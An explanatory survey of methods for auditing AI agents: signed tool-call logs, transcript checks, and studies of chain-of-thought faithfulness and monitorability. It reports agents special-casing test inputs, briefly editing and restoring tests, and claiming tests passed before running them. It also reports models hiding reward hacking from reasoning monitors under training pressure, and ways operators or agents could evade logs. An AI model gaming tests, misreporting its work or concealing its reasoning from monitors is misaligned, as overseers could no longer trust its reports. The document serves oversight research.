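The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose visible tests contradict the instructions. No correct program can pass these tests, so Ghosh counted every pass as a cheat. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 and worked in containers without network access. A program on the host computer, outside the containers, signed a record of every tool call. After each agent stopped, the host copied the agent's files and ran the original, correct tests on them.

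Under the basic prompt, Sonnet cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus on 5 of 180 and Haiku on 2 of 120. Further runs, with a warning in the prompt that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, brought the total to 55 cheats. In all 55, the agent had written code that treated the input from the contradictory test as a special case and returned the answer needed to pass.

Ghosh then asked each agent for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the special case. Before this request, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats, while Haiku had mentioned it in two of three. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text, so they had left out the special case rather than lied about it. Because the request invited disclosure, agents may admit less in reports written without such an invitation.

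| Detector | Cheats caught, of 55 | Honest runs flagged, of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge with the full record | 55 | 5 |
| Model judge with the final report only | 55 | 5 |
| Fixed rules applied to the record | 27 | 5 |

The judge needed only the final reports because the agents admitted everything in them, so its perfect score does not show that it could catch an agent that lies. The fixed rules looked for events such as edited tests, network attempts and test values copied into the program, but they missed special cases that used no copied value, such as a rule for all-zero inputs. Model judges did worse on Yang and colleagues' research tasks, staying below 85% accuracy even with a checklist for each task and the full record of the run.

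The record can also mislead an auditor who ignores the report. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a label based on the record alone marked nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and had said so in its report.

The signed record was most useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed the contradictory test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next call, so the final files did not show the change. Similarly, a discarded draw does not appear in an agent's final answer.

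In 40 further runs, Sonnet had to write a report file as part of the task. Five times, before running the tests, it claimed that they had passed. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before it finished, so only the record preserved the early claims. The host's network counter also recorded one attempted connection that the judge missed. A scripted demonstration showed that a judge can miss actions if it relies on a transcript the agent can edit, but Sonnet never edited its transcript in the 40 runs.

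Ghosh's automatic check of the record at first misjudged most of the five early claims. When an agent ran the tests and then displayed a file in the same command, the check counted the successful display as a pass for the tests. After Ghosh fixed this and a fault in how the check read the reports, it flagged all five. A rule that looks only for a successful call to a generator could make a similar mistake with a script that does several things.

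When Ghosh told Sonnet "This session is recorded," its cheats on the same 60 tasks fell from 22 to 6. They fell to 1 when Ghosh instead told it not to special-case tests and mentioned no observer, so fear of detection may not explain the effect. In another experiment, Ghosh gave Sonnet a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and wrote none of those cheats with the second tool. Four cases are too few to rule out that agents would sometimes use such a tool to hide cheating.

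The study covers short programming tasks and models from one company, and its judge, Sonnet 5.5, also produced most of the cheats. The study's detection rates would probably not carry over to random choices. A special case is visible in the code, but five claim numbers that an agent typed because it preferred them look the same as five it typed without any preference.

### Checking instructions against transcripts

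When an agent's procedure consists of instructions about how to talk rather than tool calls, an auditor can compare the transcripts with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. Nepal, Soh and colleagues did this in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2027) for a GPT-4o agent that helped young adults think about their careers. The transcripts contained 17,930 agent and participant turns from two 2025 studies that used different prompts.

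Two people first labelled the same 200 turns independently, noting for example whether the agent had praised the participant or raised a doubt. The researchers tested several language models on the turns where both people agreed, chose those that matched the human labels well enough, and had them label the rest.

| Instruction in the prompt | What the transcripts showed |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | 72% of replies complied |
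| Ask only one question at a time | 39% of replies asked for two or more answers |
| Collect at least 15 responses per session | 7% of sessions reached 15 |
| Do not automatically validate everything | 51.7% of replies contained praise, approval or reassurance |
| Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of replies challenged the participant |

Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only the rules that people could check by counting. The second and third rows show that it also broke some of those. The rule about challenging questions had no visible effect, since the rate was 1.1% in the study whose prompt didn't include it. Human labellers agreed poorly on what counted as a challenge, but such replies were rare under any interpretation. The model is old, and the two studies had different participants as well as different prompts, so the percentages are weak evidence about current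 agents.

The method is more widely useful than the figures. Nepal and colleagues advise operators to write rules that someone can verify from the transcript, such as allowing at most one phrase of praise per reply instead of telling the agent not to be too agreeable. For the expense claims, the auditor can count the calls if the agent was told to call the generator once and report its output, but has nothing to count if the agent was only told to be impartial. The auditor should also read whole sessions, because 82% of the replies kept to the length limit early in a session but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn.

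### Runs that never reach the log

An intact log can still leave out the run that matters. If the operator keeps a separate log for each run and hands over only the one it prefers, every hash and signature in that log is valid, and the log shows exactly one call to the generator.

Putting all runs into one continuous log makes it harder to hide a run. If the auditor receives every entry between Monday morning and Friday noon, the links between them show that nobody removed one from the middle. But the operator can still run the agent on another computer without a recorder, find a seed or prompt that gives the desired result, and repeat only that run with the recorder on.

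An operator could also write a whole log afterwards, a problem that regular public commitments to a private log address. One suggestion is for a company to publish a hash for every agent run. If the company later disclosed a record, outsiders could confirm that it existed at the time and that nobody had changed it since. But the number of hashes would reveal how many agents the company runs, and dips at night or at weekends could reveal how much its staff supervise them. The company could hide the number by also publishing hashes of random strings.

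In another proposal, the company keeps a log to which it can only add. Every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened, it publishes a short signed value that commits to the log's current state, so outsiders learn neither the size of the log nor when the company added to it. If the company later has to disclose an incident, it reveals the relevant entries with a zero-knowledge proof that they were in the log when a particular value was published, and that the company has not edited or deleted anything in the log since.

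This idea was sketched in an online discussion and has not been tested. Critics in the same discussion worried that the published values could leak information nobody had anticipated, and that they would become a valuable target if someone later broke the hash function. Companies already publish commitments to a growing log in Certificate Transparency, a system in which public logs record the certificates that identify websites and each log regularly signs a new Merkle root.

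For the expense claims, these commitments would stop the company from inventing Monday's log on Friday. They would also stop it from preparing several versions of the log and choosing among them, provided everyone accepts only one public series. They would not reveal a run that the company never entered. The fixed schedule even makes omissions harder to notice, because outsiders see values published at the same times whether the company logs twenty runs or one.

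### Who holds the signing key

A signature shows that someone with the key signed the entry, not that the entry is true. An operator who holds the key can record a draw that never took place, give it any time and sign it. The operator can also change an old entry, recompute the hashes that follow and sign them again. The auditor could detect this change only by comparing the new log with a hash that the operator had published or handed over earlier.

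Ghosh acknowledges this limit in Truthgate. The agent could not reach the signing key, but outsiders must rely on Ghosh's statement that the key stayed on the host computer, and the signed files list the key's isolation as "unknown". Anyone with the evidence can recompute the verdicts, and all 1,275 recomputed verdicts in the main study matched the originals. This confirms that Ghosh applied the fixed rules correctly to the recorded events, but not that the events took place. Ghosh also published hashes of the signed records, which make later changes detectable.

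A log can accurately record a draw from a generator that has been tampered with. For example, the operator could replace Python's generator with a program of the same name that never returns 17. The log would correctly show one call, its time and its output, and the output would match the agent's report. To detect the replacement, the auditor would have to inspect the program that produced the output or test it over many draws.

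A company that distrusts only its own agent can hold the signing key, but an outside auditor needs someone other than the company to control both the recorder and the key. Trusted hardware can attest which recorder program made the signatures, but it provides no evidence about a run on another machine.

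## What the agent's written reasoning can show

A log can show that an agent typed five claim numbers without calling a random number generator, but not why it chose those five. The model's chain of thought sometimes gives the reason. For example, an auditor who reads "The manager wants claim 17 left alone, so I'll pick from the others and call it random" learns more about that one draw than any statistical test could show.

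Reasoning that shows no sign of misreporting is less informative. If the agent writes "I will choose at random: 4, 9, 23, 30, 38", the sentence describes at best what the agent was trying to do, because the model may be more likely to pick some numbers than others.

The model's written list of the steps it took to apply a rule matters most when the auditor can't repeat them. An auditor can redo a sort by amount, but if the rule was to pick claims that look unusual, the written steps may be the only evidence of how the model applied it.

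### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is whether the agent's written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect a particular behaviour from that reasoning, such as sparing a claim on purpose, so it depends on the reader and the behaviour as well as the model.

Reasoning can be unfaithful and still monitorable. An agent might give a muddled and largely wrong account of how it picked the five claims but mention that a manager wanted claim 17 left out, and a reader would notice the manager's influence. Another agent might write only true sentences about the claims it picked and never mention the manager. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Meek and colleagues found in 2025 that models could appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they left out key factors. The problem was much worse in some model families than in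 others.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't see what determined an answer, so they add a cause of their own and check whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biasing features into prompts, such as a suggested answer or a set of examples in which the correct option was always A. The features changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them.

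In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor shouldn't take a long, detailed explanation as a sign of honesty.

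Both models are old by now. Young extended the test to 12 open models from nine families, the largest with 685 billion weights. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question at temperature 0.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the run counts as influenced.
4. A judge reads the reasoning from each influenced run and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

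Young used 498 questions, 300 on general academic subjects and 198 on graduate-level science, with six types of hint. One type of hint just moved the hinted option to position A. It changed few answers and added no words for a judge to look for, so it is not in the table. The other five types produced 10,276 influenced runs. The last column gives the judgments of Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge.

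| What the hint told the model | Influenced runs | Runs that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question mark this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

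Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of influenced runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and size didn't explain the difference. Two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Young suggests that models mention stolen answers more readily because their training encourages them to flag ethical violations, while deferring to an expert does not prompt them to do so. If that is right, an auditor of the expense claims should expect the lower rates, because a manager's wish resembles the professor's opinion more than a stolen answer key. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found a larger difference. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%.

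The test counts any changed answer as caused by the hint, but replies can change between runs even at temperature 0. If the answer changed for another reason, the model had no influence from the hint to report. This probably affects a minority of multiple-choice cases, because a good model usually gives the same answer twice. Random picks are supposed to vary between runs, so comparing one run that includes a note from the manager with one that doesn't would not show whether the note affected the pick.

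Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words associated with each hint. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained them, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Mentions of the hint appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so a short reply without explanation is not suspicious in itself, although Young describes this pattern as suppression. An auditor who sees only the final answer, or a product's summary of the reasoning, can still miss most of the mentions.

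### How the judge changes the result

The percentages also depend on the method used to identify acknowledgements. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three methods on the same 10,276 runs. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same search, then classified the remaining cases by a majority vote of three language models. The third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

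| Judge | Acknowledgement rate | Rate for the professor hint |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Word patterns and panel | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% |

The models almost always mentioned the professor, but often only in passing before presenting the answer as their own work. The word search counted these passing mentions as acknowledgements, while Claude Sonnet 4 often did not. In 883 runs with this hint, the combined judge found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 found none, while the reverse happened in two runs.

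Young measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were independent and each judge's overall rate stayed the same. For the professor hint, the combined judge and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of runs. Independent judges with their rates would agree on 53.7%, so kappa is only 0.06. Kappa was 0.42 for the hint about the grader.

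The choice of judge also changed which models looked most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the combined judge and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think ranked ninth and third, respectively. Young didn't have people label the runs, so we can't tell from the study which judge was right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% under Claude Sonnet 4 and 94.8% under the combined judge. It scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, which used less explicit hints and a different judging prompt.

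The difference between the judges matters in practice to an auditor. A model that writes "The manager would prefer that I skip claim 17" shows that it took the manager's wish into account, but it admits to steering only if it gives that wish as the reason for its choice, as in "I'll skip claim 17 because the manager would prefer it."

### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then had the model answer from the altered version.

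Suppose the reasoning reads, "The five largest claims are 4, 9, 23, 30 and 38." The experimenter changes 38 to 39 and lets the model continue. If the model reports 39, its answer depends on the text. If it still reports 38, it may have worked out the answer separately or corrected the mistake. In another version, the experimenter deletes everything after the first few words. If the model still gives the same answer, it didn't need the deleted steps.

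Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of a model's written reasoning on its answer varied substantially from task to task. Evidence that the reasoning determines a model's answers in arithmetic therefore doesn't show that it determines which expense claims the same model chooses.

A model can also easily pass the test for the wrong reason when its reasoning contains the choice itself. If the model writes "I will choose at random: 4, 9, 23, 30, 38" and then copies the numbers into its answer, every edit to the numbers changes the answer. The answer depends on the text, but the auditor doesn't know why the model wrote those numbers. If an experimenter instead edits the reasoning before the numbers appear, random picks would vary between runs even without the edit, so detecting an effect would take many runs and a comparison of frequencies.

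When an agent reports following a rule, the developer can sometimes guarantee that the written steps produce the answer. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) had a model translate questions into formal steps, such as a Python program, and ran them to get the answer. An auditor can rerun the program, but this works only for rules the model can turn into code.

### Comparing the text with internal activity

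A more direct test is to look inside the model while it works. The closest published case to a misdescribed procedure is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), where Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

One part of the model's computation estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum must end in 5. The model combined these results to get 95 and did not add the digits column by column. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

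The model's answer was right, and the method it described was a correct way to add, but the researchers had observed it using a different one. Nothing suggests that the model had a motive to mislead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own internal method for doing the sum. An agent's report such as "I picked at random" or "I weighed each claim by amount and age" could be wrong for the same reason.

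The example is limited evidence about reasoning text. The model explained its answer after giving it, so the explanation could not have affected the result. If it had written out the carrying step first, it could have used what it wrote. The researchers also traced a simplified replacement for the model, which captures only part of the original computation. An outside auditor would need the model's weights and a great deal of time to repeat this work for one choice.

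A less resource-intensive approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the task or the reply from a model's activations (its intermediate numbers). *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) used probes to compare what a model represents internally with what it writes. The study gave seven models 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by missing or contradictory information. One probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and another predicted whether the model would treat it as solvable in its text.

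Both probes did better than chance on every model, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.87 for real solvability and 0.83 to 0.94 for the text. When a model invented a solution to an unsolvable problem, the activations linked to its wording differed more from those in honest refusals than the activations linked to real solvability did. The model could therefore carry information about the missing data and still write as if nothing were wrong.

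Warning the models that a problem might be unsolvable also mainly changed the wording. In 34.6% of Gemma 4 31B's cases, a mild warning changed the text probe's prediction but not the solvability probe's. The reverse happened in 6.6% of cases. However, Xiros and colleagues trained the solvability probe on the correct labels, so it shows that the information was available inside the model, but not that the model relied on it.

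Xiros and colleagues also cite Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), who compared two ways of predicting whether a model would use a planted hint: probing its activations and having a language model read its entire reasoning text. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as the language model. Probes applied after the reasoning did better, so the text left out some of what the activations contained. These probes detect particular hints or unsolvable problems, so an auditor would still need labelled examples of honest and steered choices to train one for the expense claims.

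### What models can report about their own choices

Models can sometimes report accurately on how they make choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices about things such as flats, loans and holidays, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. For example, a model might learn to value natural light twice as much as quiet surroundings. The training data showed choices but did not include the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, their answers tracked the weights they had learned.

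This result is convincing because the weights were random, so a model could not have reproduced them by guessing what a sensible buyer would care about. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for choices whose weights the researchers had not trained into the model. But the models reported on stable preferences across many decisions, and an accurate report of those preferences would not show what decided one particular choice.

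Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, studied preferences that models already had. Models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. The researchers tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini, with and without reasoning. From each model's earlier choices, they estimated a weight βₓ for each attribute x and used the weights to predict new choices:

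ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σₓ βₓdₓ

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, dₓ is A's rating on attribute x minus B's, and β₀ is any general leaning towards A. Suppose a model has weights of 1.2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for adherence, and no general leaning. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and adherence but one level worse on safety, the sum is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the model should choose A about 71% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so an explanation that names adherence as the main reason doesn't match the estimated weights.

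The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, but the attribute a model named matched the estimated one only 61% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software choices to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy choices. The models rarely named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their explanations were at least plausible.

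The 61% may understate how often the models correctly reported the reasons for their choices. The researchers took the estimated attribute from the option their formula predicted, so when the formula predicted the wrong option, a reason given for the model's actual choice would almost always fail to match the estimate. If every match came from the correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be about 76%. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem because they had set the weights themselves.

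Asking models general questions about their behaviour gives even weaker results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. They tested 12 model configurations from six developers on nine sets of tests. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, making the predictions close to useless.

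The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, and using other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models had some idea of how AI assistants behave but showed no special knowledge of their own habits. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at this than the smaller models.

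The only consistent effect of the question's wording was that the models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. An auditor who asks an agent whether it ever favours a department should therefore expect a flattering answer. These predictions covered behaviour across many cases, so the findings apply less directly to an explanation an agent gives while making a single choice.

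### Reading the reasoning for signs of misconduct

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful, because an auditor often needs only one revealing sentence. In Betley and colleagues' weekend-activity experiments, such sentences showed that some picks were deliberate, while the answers alone would have shown only a statistical preference.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) tested a reader of this kind on programming agents. One model read the reasoning of another, o3-mini, and looked for reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly). Reading the reasoning was far more effective than watching the agent's actions and outputs alone. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini even though o3-mini is the more capable model.

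A shortcut in a program leaves traces in the code, but when an agent picks five claim numbers unaided, its written reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation.

Written reasoning will probably also reveal less about a simple pick than about a hard task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning is most promising for hard tasks, because the model has to use the text as working memory and can't easily leave out the important steps. A model doesn't need working memory to avoid claim 17, so it can do so without writing anything about the claim, as the hint experiments showed with whole exam questions.

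How much of its reasoning a model writes down can also depend on the model's design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report, published before the model's release, that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth. According to the report, the technique allows a model to work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. If a model does more of its work this way, a reader has less written reasoning to check.

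Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test didn't exist yet. An auditor therefore can't assume that results for one model apply to another, or that the developer measured this ability before release.

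### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make the reasoning less informative without improving the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested hacking became 26% more common.

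The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the suspicious features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

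Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the drop. The evidence comes from one small run and one comparison, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

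OpenAI found a similar effect in earlier monitoring experiments. Training on the monitor's verdict improved the agents when the pressure was light. Under stronger pressure, the agents learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning but kept cheating.

A model rewarded only for its results can also learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. When Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where a hint gave away the rewarded answer, the models learned to use the hint, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An auditor who relies on reasoning text therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, and outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account of this.

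### How much an admission counts

An admission of steering is much stronger evidence than a statement of fairness. A model has little reason to write that it is sparing claim 17 for the manager's sake unless that consideration influenced its choice. But it could write "I will choose at random" before a fair choice, a biased one or a deliberate one. Blandfort and Pawar's results also suggest that models tend to describe their choices in flattering terms, which is another reason to give a claim of fairness less weight than an admission.

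A Bayes factor comparing steered with honest runs quantifies the difference. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of steering and assumes that 1% of honest runs contain something that looks like an admission. The table uses two of the measured acknowledgement rates.

| Steered runs that admit it | Suspicion after an admission | Suspicion if there is no admission |
|---|---|---|
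| 25%, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74% | 7.8% |
| 69.7%, the average in Young's study | 89% | 3.3% |

If models admitted steering as rarely as Chen and colleagues' models mentioned the rewarded hints, in about 2% of cases, reasoning with no admission would lower the auditor's suspicion only from 10% to 9.8%. A sentence such as "this choice is random" would not help much, since a model that hides its reason can write that too.

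The figures after an admission depend heavily on the assumed 1%. Young's judges read only runs in which the answer had switched to the hinted option, so the study doesn't show how often an uninfluenced run would seem to contain an admission. If honest runs often mention the manager in passing, the auditor has to look for a sentence that gives the manager's wish as the reason for the choice. As with other logs, an operator who can edit the reasoning text can delete an admission.
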